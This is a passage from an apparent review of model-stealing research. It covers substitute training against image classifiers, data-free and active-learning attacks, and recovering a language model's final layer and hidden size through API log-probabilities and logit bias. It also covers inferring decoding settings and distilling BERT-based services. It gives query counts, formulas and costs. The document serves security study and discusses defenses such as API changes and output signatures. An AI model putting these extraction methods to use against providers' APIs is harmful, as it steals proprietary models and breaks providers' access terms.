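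Doubling the inputs every round soon becomes expensive. Papernot and colleagues therefore let the set double for the first σ rounds and afterwards extended only a random sample of κ inputs per round. After ρ rounds, an attacker who started with n inputs has made

n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

queries. With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds take 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

This approach is much less suitable for an attacker who wants a working replacement. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), it has succeeded only on small datasets.

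### Large pools of public images

An attacker with no examples from the target's task can send it other images. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, queried image classifiers with random photographs unrelated to the targets' training data and trained substitutes on the returned probabilities. The substitutes performed well, even when their architecture differed from the target's. They also used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to choose which images to send, and this reduced the number of queries needed in some settings. They made a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service for as little as $30.

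Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack independently. They sent each target 100,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The results varied with the task:

| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Share of target's classes also in ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech, 256 classes) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 42% |
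| Bird species (CUBS, 200 classes) | 77.2% | 70.9% | 1% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB, 43 classes) | 98.1% | 94.8% | 0% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10, 10 classes) | 94.6% | 88.2% | 0% |
| Eye disease in retina scans (5 classes) | 71.1% | 53.5% | 0% |

The retina copy lost the most accuracy, perhaps partly because ordinary photographs look so little like retina scans. That can't be the whole explanation, since the traffic-sign copy did well with the same photographs.

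The attack also worked less well when the attacker used a different architecture, sent less varied images or received only labels. For the CIFAR10 target, *Attackers Can Do Better* reports an accuracy of 53.6% with labels alone, compared with 88.2% with probabilities. One plausible reason is that the target assigns a label even to unrelated pictures. If it labels a teapot as a frog, the probabilities also show how close the other classes came.

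Label-only attacks can exceed that low figure. One in the same comparison used unrelated images and reached 83.06% accuracy on CIFAR10 with only 30,000 queries. It chose its queries more carefully and also used self-supervised learning, a way of learning from images without labels.

### Letting the copy choose

Active learning is a standard way to train a model when labels are expensive. It collects labels only for the examples expected to improve the model most. In model stealing, the target provides these labels. Oliynyk and colleagues credit Chandrasekaran and colleagues with exploring this connection, and several later attacks use active learning.

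The attacker starts with a random batch of queries and trains a first copy. This copy then ranks the remaining inputs, for example by the uncertainty of its own predictions:

H(x) = −Σₖ g_k(x) · ln g_k(x).

H is zero if the copy assigns all probability to one class and highest if it assigns every class the same probability. The attacker sends the highest-ranked inputs to the target, retrains the copy and ranks the remaining inputs again. Ranking requires no queries to the target, because it uses only the copy.

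*Attackers Can Do Better* reports that, in tests with artificial images, active learning raised fidelity by 3 to 5 percentage points with 10,000 queries. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries, it was unreliable and sometimes made the copy slightly worse, possibly because a copy trained on so few answers is too poor to guide the choice of inputs. The choice of inputs can matter more than their number. Against one target, 10,000 selected images gave a fidelity of 78.55%, while all 45,000 images in the pool gave 77.28%.

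### Generators and the cost of missing gradients

Some attackers have no suitable images at all. In a data-free attack, they train a second network, the generator, to turn random numbers into inputs. Its images don't have to look like anything. As *D-ADD* (2025) describes, some of these attacks look for inputs that the target classifies with high confidence, while others look for inputs on which the target and the copy disagree. In the second kind, the generator and the copy have opposite goals. The attacker trains the generator to increase the disagreement

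D(x) = Σₖ | f_k(x) − g_k(x) |

and trains the copy to reduce it.

The data-free attacks MAZE and Data-Free Model Extraction need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*. A main reason they need so many is that the attacker can't see inside the target.

To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how D would change if each value in the input changed slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, ∂D/∂x. Developers normally calculate gradients by working backwards through a network's layers. That works for the copy and the generator, but D also depends on the target, whose layers are hidden. The attacker therefore uses a zeroth-order estimate, which needs only the target's outputs:

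∂D/∂x ≈ (d/m) Σⱼ [ ( D(x + εuⱼ) − D(x) ) / ε ] · uⱼ.

Here, d is the number of values in the input, ε is a small step, and u₁ to u_m are random directions of length 1. Each bracket measures how steeply D rises in one direction. Multiplying that slope by the direction and averaging over many random directions gives the true gradient divided by d, so the formula multiplies the average by d.

Each image now takes m + 1 queries instead of one. For a batch of 256 images, one generator update takes 512 queries with a single direction per image, and 2,816 with ten. A budget of 20 million queries therefore allows at most about 39,000 updates with one direction, or 7,100 with ten.

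The estimates are also very noisy. A CIFAR10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. A random direction in a space that large is almost at right angles to the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, where 1 would mean perfect alignment. It falls to about 0.0026 for images of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers.

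When the target returns only labels, a tiny change to the input almost never changes the label, so the differences in the formula contain almost no information about the target. The attacker has to guide the generator some other way, for instance with the copy's gradients.

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) reviews 47 attacks on image classifiers. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues doubt that such attacks are a practical threat to complex models. On average, the attacks need more than 100 queries for every image in the target's training set, and the experiments used small images. The review cites a survey of practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, which found that in most cases outsiders couldn't query the deployed model at all. Some of the other models allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries. However, unlimited access was the second most common answer, so making millions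 of queries may sometimes be realistic, though query monitoring could still cut the attacker off early.

### Borrowing a generator

Attackers can avoid training a generator by downloading one. *Attackers Can Do Better* used Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from text, to create images resembling the target's data. With 10,000 of these images, chosen by active learning, a copy of a CIFAR10 classifier reached 78.51% accuracy from labels alone. Earlier label-only attacks reached 84% to 88% but used 8 million queries.

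The attacker may not realise how poor such a copy is. With 10,000 queries and no active learning, copies agreed with the target on about 92% of held-out artificial images but only 73% of real test images. The artificial images were easier to classify than real ones. Copies trained on CINIC-10, a larger and harder collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR10, agreed with the target on 74% of the attacker's own held-out images and 85% of the real test set, so the attacker would underestimate their fidelity.

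The attacker also has to know how to prompt the image model. Stealix, an attack from Zhuang (2025), *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, automates this by evolving the prompts so that the pictures come closer to the target's training data. Another attack in the same work targets medical models that read both images and text. It alters ordinary photographs to suit the medical domain, so the attacker doesn't need any medical images.

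Calling these attacks "data-free" is misleading because Stable Diffusion was trained on an enormous number of real pictures, even if the attacker has none. Oliynyk and colleagues point out in their 2025 review that some papers use the term for attacks that involve no real data at any stage, while others use it for attacks where only the final copy must be trained without real data.

### Results side by side

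The table shows how much the results depend on the inputs and the type of answer. In the *Attackers Can Do Better* experiments marked with an asterisk, all the copies are of the same target.

| Inputs | Target and its accuracy | Answers | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 drawn digits and synthetic variations | Digits, 95.0% | Labels | 6,400 | 67.0% | Not given | Papernot and colleagues |
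| ImageNet photographs | Traffic signs, 98.1% | Probabilities | 100,000 | 94.8% | Not given | Atli and colleagues |
| ImageNet photographs | CIFAR10, 94.6% | Probabilities | 100,000 | 88.2% | Not given | Atli and colleagues |
| Target's own training images* | CIFAR10, 93.6% | Labels | 10,000 | 92.0% | 91.0% | *Attackers Can Do Better* |
| CINIC-10 images* | CIFAR10, 93.6% | Labels | 10,000 | 84.8% | 84.7% | *Attackers Can Do Better* |
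| Stable Diffusion images* | CIFAR10, 93.6% | Labels | 10,000 | 73.7% | 73.4% | *Attackers Can Do Better* |
| Stable Diffusion images, active learning* | CIFAR10, 93.6% | Labels | 10,000 | 78.5% | 78.6% | *Attackers Can Do Better* |
| Generators trained during the attack (several papers) | CIFAR10, 90.7–95.5% | Probabilities | 8–30 million | 84.7–94.0% | 92.1% in one paper | *Attackers Can Do Better* |
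| Generators trained during the attack (several papers) | CIFAR10, 82.5–95.5% | Labels | 1.6–20 million | 29.6–87.9% | Not given | *Attackers Can Do Better* |

### How much of the copy comes from the target?

A substitute can be highly accurate even if the attacker stole little from the target. It may have started as a pretrained model that could already recognise most of what the task required, or the attacker's images may have come from the target's own training set.

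Pretraining the substitute makes a large difference. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the weakest target was SimpleNet, a small network trained from scratch to 91.76% accuracy. After 1,000 queries with CIFAR10 images, a substitute SimpleNet, also trained from scratch, was 50.26% accurate. A substitute ResNet-18, a widely used image network, was pretrained on ImageNet and reached 82.20% with the same number of queries. With 45,000 queries, the gap shrank from 32 percentage points to 5. The comparison is imperfect because the two substitutes also had different architectures.

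Some copies were more accurate than their target. A pretrained ResNet-34, a deeper version of ResNet-18, was 96.29% accurate after 45,000 queries to the same SimpleNet. The target had misclassified 824 of the 10,000 test images. The reported percentages imply that the copy classified 594 of these correctly and repeated the target's mistake on only 160. Much of the copy's accuracy must have come from its pretraining, its architecture and the images themselves, since training on the target's answers couldn't have taught it to avoid those mistakes.

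The attacker queried the target with CIFAR10's training images, the same images the target had been trained on. A classifier usually gets nearly all its training images right, so the target's answers were probably close to CIFAR10's public labels. An attacker with those labels would have had little reason to query the target.

The results for other images support this explanation. After 45,000 queries to a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, ResNet-18 copies had a fidelity of 93.40% when the queries were the target's training images and 89.64% when they were CINIC-10 images. But the reported figures imply that the CINIC-10 copy repeated about 43% of the target's mistakes, compared with about 30% for the other copy. Some of this difference could be coincidence, because a less accurate copy makes more mistakes and so matches more of the target's by chance. Still, the CINIC-10 copy may have learned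 more about the target's particular faults despite its lower fidelity, and an attacker planning to fool the target needs to know those faults.

Fidelity has to be high whenever both models are accurate. If the target is right on 93.61% of test images and the copy on 95.29%, they must agree on at least 88.90%, even if they were trained independently. The measured fidelity of 93.40% is less impressive compared with that minimum. *Attackers Can Do Better* argues that the target's accuracy limits fidelity, because copies learn the target's correct answers much more easily than its mistakes. The general pattern is convincing, but the limit isn't strict, since the ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet had a fidelity of 91.95%, slightly above the target's accuracy of 91.76%.

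Overlap can be hard to spot. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR10's pictures with shrunken ones from ImageNet, so an attacker who uses all of it against a CIFAR10 target queries the target with some of its own training images. Counting shared class names can also miss similarities. Atli and colleagues found no overlap between CIFAR10 and ImageNet this way, although both contain many animals and vehicles. Their targets and copies also all started from a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, the source of the queries.

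Their traffic-sign result is better evidence that the target's answers matter. Pretraining on ImageNet can teach a network to recognise shapes and colours, but it can't teach the network which of the target's 43 outputs stands for which sign, so that information had to come from the target. It remains unclear how many labelled photographs of signs would have given the attacker an equally good model.

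Answering that question requires a baseline in which the attacker trains the same substitute, with the same pretraining and images, without the target. The labels could come from people, from a public model or from the dataset itself. The contribution of the theft is then

Gain = Accuracy(trained with the target's answers) − Accuracy(trained without them).

The same subtraction works for fidelity. If an attacker couldn't realistically get labels for all the images, the baseline should use only as many labels as they could get for the same money.

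The main comparisons discussed here don't include this baseline. Atli and colleagues compare the copy's accuracy with the target's and with the original Knockoff Nets results. *Attackers Can Do Better* compares 180 attack configurations with one another and with earlier attacks. It suggests training a substitute on the original data with the true labels, but as a way to choose an architecture. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers compare their attacks with earlier ones and test the effect of each component, but they don't recommend a run without the target.

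### Other weaknesses in the evidence

The same review shows how hard it is to compare published attacks. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers into 24 possible scenarios, based on the attacker's data, the type of answer, and whether the target and the copy had the same architecture. Six scenarios had no papers, and none had more than 11. Few papers defined their scenario explicitly, and some of those didn't follow it, so the reviewers had to work out most of the scenarios from the experiments.

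Basic details were often missing:

- Only 7 of the 47 papers stated whether the target was pretrained, and only 18 did so for the substitute.
- No measure of success appeared in every paper. Accuracy was the most common, although it means little without the target's accuracy.
- Papers that measured how well fooling inputs transfer to the target allowed very different amounts of alteration, from 0.01 to 0.9.

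The targets were also mostly easy. All but two papers attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10, handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing. Only eight used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and none used a vision transformer or another recent leading design. Success on easy targets doesn't always carry over to harder ones. For example, one attack that queries with random noise works on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10.

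Researchers also disagree about what data the attacker starts with. Some count only the target's training images as "original" data, while others include any images from the same source. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses a setup that favours the attacker. It divides each dataset into 60% for training the target, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing. The attacker never sees the target's training examples but has others from the same source, which a real attacker may not be able to find.

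The usual tests can also underestimate the danger because they check whether the attacker has copied everything the target does, while a thief may want only part of it. The review describes work by Okada and colleagues in which attackers who copied only some of a classifier's classes got better results from the same number of queries.

The papers also disagree about architecture. Atli and colleagues found that attacks got worse if the copy's architecture differed from the target's. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, matching the architecture mattered less than using a network suited to the amount and difficulty of the data. With 1,000 queries to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a ResNet-18 copy reached 82.50% fidelity and a ResNet-34 copy reached 78.74%. With 45,000 queries, the ResNet-34 copy was very slightly ahead.

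### Encoders, graph networks and control policies

In a 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, almost half of them on image classifiers. Research on other models is more scattered, though the attacks use much the same training loop.

An image encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs can use for search or classification. The attacker can train a copy to produce similar lists by minimising the squared distance between them:

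L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖ g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ) ‖².

Each answer contains hundreds of numbers, so a query to an encoder can reveal much more than a query that returns a single label.

Graph neural networks make predictions about connected items, such as people in a social network. The prediction for one person may depend on that person's contacts, so the attacker has to choose or invent the connections as well as the individual records.

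A reinforcement-learning policy chooses actions, such as how to adjust a data centre's cooling. The attacker sends it descriptions of situations and trains a copy on the actions it chooses. It is hard to know which situations the policy normally encounters, and a copy trained on unrealistic ones may fail in practice. Zhuang presents a method for stealing such policies without access to their environment. Language models are a special case because their answers are text that an attacker can use as training data.

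## Recovering parts of a large language model through its API

The last layer of a large language model is simple enough to attack, although nobody has found a way to solve for all of the model's weights. In March 2024, two teams independently showed that ordinary customers could learn about this layer through commercial APIs. One team recovered most of the information in the layer for two OpenAI models, spending $4 on one and $12 on the other.

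### Why the logits reveal the last layer

For each prompt p, the earlier layers of a language model produce a hidden vector g(p), which is a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix W, which has h columns and one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p).

The result z contains one logit per token. V is usually much larger than h. In Meta's first LLaMA models, for instance, V is 32,000 and h is between 4,096 and 8,192. In GPT-4, V is about 100,000.

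The V logits therefore depend on only h numbers. Each logit vector is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so all logit vectors lie in an h-dimensional subspace of the V-dimensional space. Similarly, a flat sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room.

Suppose a tiny model has V = 5 and h = 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Three prompts might give these results:

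| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0, 1) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5, −2) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5, −3) |

An attacker who sees only the logits can notice that C equals B minus A. The logits for every further prompt will also be a combination of A and B, so the attacker can infer that h is 2.

### From logits to h and W

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this observation into an attack. The attacker sends n random prompts, with n larger than h, and puts the logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Then

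Q = W · H,

where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of Q, meaning the number of its columns that are independent of one another, can't be more than h. If the prompts are varied enough, it is exactly h.

On a real model, rounding errors make every column look slightly independent, so the attacker can't simply count. Instead, they use singular value decomposition, a standard method that factors the matrix as

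Q = U · Σ · Rᵀ.

Σ is zero everywhere off its diagonal. The diagonal holds the singular values in decreasing order, which measure how far the data extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. For the three prompts above, they are √90 ≈ 9.49, √20 ≈ 4.47 and 0. Rounding turns the zero into a small number, so the attacker takes h to be the number of singular values before the largest proportional drop.

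Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open models. With Pythia-1.4B, which has h = 2,048, the drop appeared only after they sent more than 2,048 prompts. Their estimate of h was within 1 of the true value for five of the six models. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, because at the model's default precision its hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions.

The same decomposition gives the attacker a version of W. After the singular values that are only rounding noise have been dropped, U · Σ equals W · G, where G is an unknown invertible matrix of size h × h. In the tiny example, the attacker can skip the decomposition and use the logits for A and B as the two columns of the stolen matrix. Its rows are (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (0, 5) and (1, −2). These are the rows of W multiplied by

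G = [1 3; 2 1],

whose columns are the secret hidden vectors for A and B.

Queries can't determine G completely. Carlini and colleagues prove that, in all the common transformer designs, a developer could rotate the hidden vectors and undo the rotation in W without changing any output. With V = 100,000 and h = 4,096, W has about 410 million entries and G about 17 million, so the attacker is missing only around 4% as many numbers as W contains. But G mixes all the weights in each row, so the attacker doesn't know any single weight.

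To check the stolen matrices, Carlini and colleagues used the true W to find the best G and measured the remaining difference. The typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix. They also suggest that an attacker might be able to find G itself if the provider stores weights as 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, as providers often do, because in principle only the right G would put every weight on one of the permitted values. Searching for it is NP-hard in general, although it might be easier for particular models.

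### Getting logits from an API that hides them

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a "logit bias" of between −100 and 100 to up to 300 tokens, for example to stop the model from using certain words. An attacker could combine these two features to recover every logit.

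A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens. The attacker picks the most likely token as a reference, R, and adds a large bias B to another token, i, to push it into the top five. If the API then returns log-probabilities y_i and y_R, the constant cancels:

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

For prompt A in the tiny model, token 3 has the highest logit. If the attacker adds a bias of 10 to token 4, the log-probabilities are −0.0015 for token 4 and −7.0015 for token 3. The difference is 7, and subtracting the bias leaves −3, which matches the true logits of 0 for token 4 and 3 for token 3. The attacker learns only the differences between logits, but these are sufficient.

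Each query can compare four tokens with the reference, so recovering a full vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. Finding h takes far fewer queries per prompt, because the attacker can measure the same few thousand tokens each time, as long as the number of tokens is greater than h.

Stricter APIs also leak logits. If an API returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of −1, lowering another token's logit makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the increase reveals the other token's probability. If the API returns no log-probabilities, the attacker can raise a token's bias until the token overtakes the most likely one. The bias needed is the difference between their logits. The best version of this attack adjusts many tokens at once and takes 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the attack that uses the top five tokens'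 log-probabilities.

Random variation in the API's answers is another obstacle. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (March 2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found that OpenAI's API could answer the same query in several slightly different ways, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query and used the gap between those tokens' log-probabilities to identify which version had answered, so they could avoid mixing results from different versions.

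### What the attack found at OpenAI

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that were on sale in January 2024:

| Model | Size of hidden vector (h) | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
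| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5 sizes. The paper says at one point that both attacks worked on all five models, but its results show that the team extracted W only from ada and babbage. The team skipped this step for the other three to protect the weights.

Carlini and colleagues also found evidence that ada and babbage use LayerNorm just before the last layer, rather than RMSNorm, which some other language models use. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm subtracts the average from the hidden vector, so the differences between hidden vectors have one dimension fewer than the vectors themselves. The researchers found this missing dimension in both models.

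The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and both Google and OpenAI changed their APIs. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities its API returned. The team's web post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, dates this change to March 3, shortly after Google's. The change blocked the cheap attacks but not the ones that use only logit bias.

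Finlayson and colleagues think attackers could still get past this protection because it relied mainly on the cost of the remaining attacks. Once attackers know the subspace, they need only about h logits from each new answer and can calculate the rest. In the tiny model, if the first two logits are 4 and 3, the others must be 7, 5 and −1. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model like GPT-3.5 with access to log-probabilities, this reduces the number of queries needed for a full answer from about 20,000 to 800. One attacker could pay to find the subspace and share it with everyone else.

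### Guessing the size of GPT-3.5

Finlayson and colleagues used the same low-rank argument to estimate h for another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of next-token probabilities in February 2024, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. But they guessed that the true value was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only make h look larger. About 500 corrupted answers would explain the difference.

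The explanation is possible, but the preference for powers of two is weak evidence for it, because some models have a hidden dimension (h) that is not a power of two. Carlini and colleagues found that h is 1,536 for babbage-002. For two of the LLaMA models, it is 5,120 and 6,656.

Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo had around 7 billion active parameters, like most known models with h = 4,096. This estimate is even less certain because it depends on the first guess and on the model having typical proportions. They noted that the total could be much higher if OpenAI used a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters work on each token.

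### Identifying a model from its outputs

Two different models almost never have the same subspace, so the subspace can show which model produced a set of logits. If someone claims that (4, 3, 7, 5, 0) came from the tiny model, an auditor can reject the claim, because the last number would have to be −1. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on versions of Pythia-70M saved at different points in training. The logits from one version fitted only that version's subspace, not even those of the versions saved just before and after it.

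Knowing the subspace that a model's logits occupy could help customers detect unannounced changes. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the subspace doesn't, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the subspace also changes, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. An auditor could also catch a company that secretly resells an open model against its licence, although the company could avoid detection by slightly retraining the model.

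Anyone who has carried out the attack can invent logits that fit the subspace, so a match doesn't prove that the model produced them. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a test that is harder to fake. Nearly all language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which places it on the surface of a sphere. The last layer then stretches the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. If the tiny model rescaled its hidden vectors, its logits would all lie on a single ellipse within the plane.

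They generated outputs from four open models: Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss. In every case, the model that produced the output was the closest match by several orders of magnitude, even after they adjusted the outputs to fit the other models' subspaces.

To forge such an output, an attacker would apparently first have to work out the ellipse. With h = 4,096, this takes about 8.4 million full outputs, compared with 4,096 for the subspace. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the team estimated the cost of collecting them:

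- about $1,000 for babbage-002
- about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming that h is 4,650
- over $16 million for a model as wide as Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices.

The attacker would also have to fit an ellipse to the data, which takes time proportional to h⁶, so doubling h makes the fit take 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the fit would take thousands of years on 64 processors for a typical model with 70 billion parameters. But they timed ellipses of at most 256 dimensions and describe the extrapolation as a rough guide. They also can't rule out a quicker way to forge outputs.

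The ellipse would also reveal most of what the 2024 attack couldn't. An attacker who knew the ellipse would know W up to a rotation, rather than only up to an arbitrary matrix G. Finlayson and colleagues recovered these extra details accurately from a model with one million parameters and h = 64.

### Recovering the decoding settings

The text a language model writes depends on both its probabilities and how the provider chooses to pick tokens from them. The temperature, T, divides the logits before the softmax, and a low value favours the most likely tokens. Top-k sampling picks only from the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling picks from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

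An attacker can work out some of a model's sampling settings by sending the same prompt many times and counting the first tokens of the responses. If a service uses top-k sampling with k = 40, no prompt will produce more than 40 different first tokens, however often the attacker repeats it. If the maximum varies from prompt to prompt, top-p sampling is more likely. The temperature T affects how often each token appears. Two tokens whose logits differ by 1 appear in a ratio of about 2.7 to 1 when T = 1, and 7.4 to 1 when T = 0.5. To calculate T, the attacker has to learn the difference in logits some other way, for instance from an API that returns log-probabilities for the same model.

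*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) claims to present the first attack of this kind. It argues that the settings are worth protecting because companies are willing to spend heavily to find good ones. The attack is mainly useful against services that hide their settings, since some APIs let customers choose the temperature.

### One layer is not a working copy

In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, W accounts for only about 2% of the weights. The stolen layer can turn a hidden vector into logits, but the attacker can't calculate the hidden vector for a new prompt without the rest of the model, so they would still have to query the target for every answer.

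Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. The attack relies on the last step being linear, and the earlier layers contain non-linear operations. They acknowledge that stealing the last layer seems to have no immediate practical consequences and leave open whether such attacks are more dangerous than distillation. Finlayson and colleagues likewise argued in 2024 that knowing h wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. An attacker mainly gains information the provider wanted to keep secret, especially the model's width, which is often related to its total size.

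Other research on language models has also mostly recovered isolated parts. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists decoding algorithms, prompts and the last layer as examples, although a prompt is text rather than part of the model. The paper itself studies the theft of whole models, but only for hidden Markov models, a much older and simpler kind of language model, and for a broader class that includes them. *Towards Reverse Engineering of Language Models* (Ti, Ye and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on different aspects of a model, which it calls "reverse engineering".

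### What APIs still reveal

Few commercial APIs still return the log-probabilities these attacks use. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major provider to offer them, and only for a handful of models. Even for those, customers needed workarounds. The team still considered the logit-bias method usable on OpenAI's two main text interfaces, so the changes of 2024 had not fully blocked it.

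In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) write that access to token probabilities had become increasingly rare by June 2026. They presume that providers restrict access to prevent model stealing and attacks that reconstruct a customer's or provider's prompt from the probabilities. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that even the top two logits can hold slightly more information than the generated text.

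Hiding the probabilities may not be enough if an API still shows the order of the tokens. Finlayson and colleagues repeated the 2024 attack using each token's rank in place of its logit. They again found a sharp drop in the singular values at position h and recovered an approximation of W up to an unknown matrix. Ranks work because tokens whose logits tend to rise and fall together also tend to move up and down the ranking together. The mathematical argument assumes that the hidden vectors roughly follow a normal distribution and that every token's logit varies by about the same amount. In Pythia-70M, the first assumption held only roughly and the second held well, but the attack still worked fairly well on real text.

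According to the paper, this overturns the assumption that stealing the last layer requires log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues had already done so without log-probabilities in 2024, but they needed a numerical logit bias. The ranking attack needs neither, which weakens one of the defences they had proposed, replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens. An attacker can use such a list to recover the full ranking by repeatedly asking for the most likely token and banning it, until the whole vocabulary is ranked.

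The copy of W recovered from rankings is much less precise than the one recovered from logits. For Pythia-70M, the stolen matrix can produce almost none of the rankings that the true matrix can. The team also proves that finding a matrix that allows exactly the same rankings is NP-hard, so a ranking could serve as another test of which model produced an output.

Providers can block the attack by returning only the top-ranked tokens. For Pythia-70M, about 370 tokens were typically enough to distinguish it from a very similar model, but it took around 16,000 for the stolen matrix to become more accurate than the similar model's matrix. Finlayson and colleagues suggest a limit of h tokens. On Olmo 3 8B, where h is 4,096, that limit also kept the stolen matrix less accurate than a related model's matrix.

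## Copying a language model's behaviour by distillation

Attackers who want a language model they can run without the target usually train another model on text generated by the target. Most start with a base model that has already learned to write, and acquired many facts and skills, from a huge body of text. This makes copying cheap but, as with pretrained image models, makes it hard to tell how much of the copy's ability came from the target.

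### The pipeline

The process has four steps and an optional fifth:

1. Choose prompts. They can come from public collections of exam questions, from conversations that users have posted online, or from a language model that invents questions in the style of a few examples.
2. Send the prompts to the target and save its answers, along with its reasoning traces if it shows them.
3. Filter the results. This can mean removing duplicates and broken text, comparing maths answers with known solutions, or running code to see if it works.
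4. Fine-tune the base model on what remains, which means training it further on this small, specialised dataset.
5. Sometimes, continue with preference training. The copy writes two answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training makes that answer more likely and the other less likely. The target can be the judge.

For a prompt xᵢ and the target's answer yᵢ, made up of the tokens yᵢ₁, yᵢ₂ and so on, fine-tuning reduces the loss

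L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ ln P( yᵢⱼ | xᵢ, yᵢ₁ … yᵢ₍ⱼ₋₁₎ ),

where P is the copy's probability for the token the target wrote, given the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. If the attacker has a reasoning trace, it goes in front of the answer and the sum covers both.

An attacker who could see the target's probabilities would train on them instead of on its text, as in the attacks on image classifiers. With text, the attacker misses much more. For a 500-token answer and a vocabulary of 100,000, the attacker sees 500 tokens instead of 50 million probabilities. Repeating the prompt gives another sample, but the answers soon diverge, so the attacker rarely sees two samples of the next token after the same preceding text.

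The loss also trains the copy only on text that the target generated, but in use the copy has to continue from its own text, including its own mistakes.

### Copying services built on BERT

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied models they had built themselves from BERT, a public pretrained language model. The copies also started from BERT. The researchers estimated costs from Google's prices for similar services.

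Some queries were entirely nonsense. For the question-answering model, the researchers strung random words together into a passage, picked words from it to form a "question", and added a word such as "what" at the front and a question mark at the end. Other queries paired real Wikipedia passages with nonsense questions.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target's score | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
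|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? (SST2) | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no (BoolQ) | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |

The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The BoolQ copy is worse than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. With 50 times as many queries, which cost about $516, the copy reached 72.7%.

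Hiding the probabilities made little difference. Copies trained on labels alone lost at most 0.8 percentage points, whereas copies of image classifiers often lose much more.

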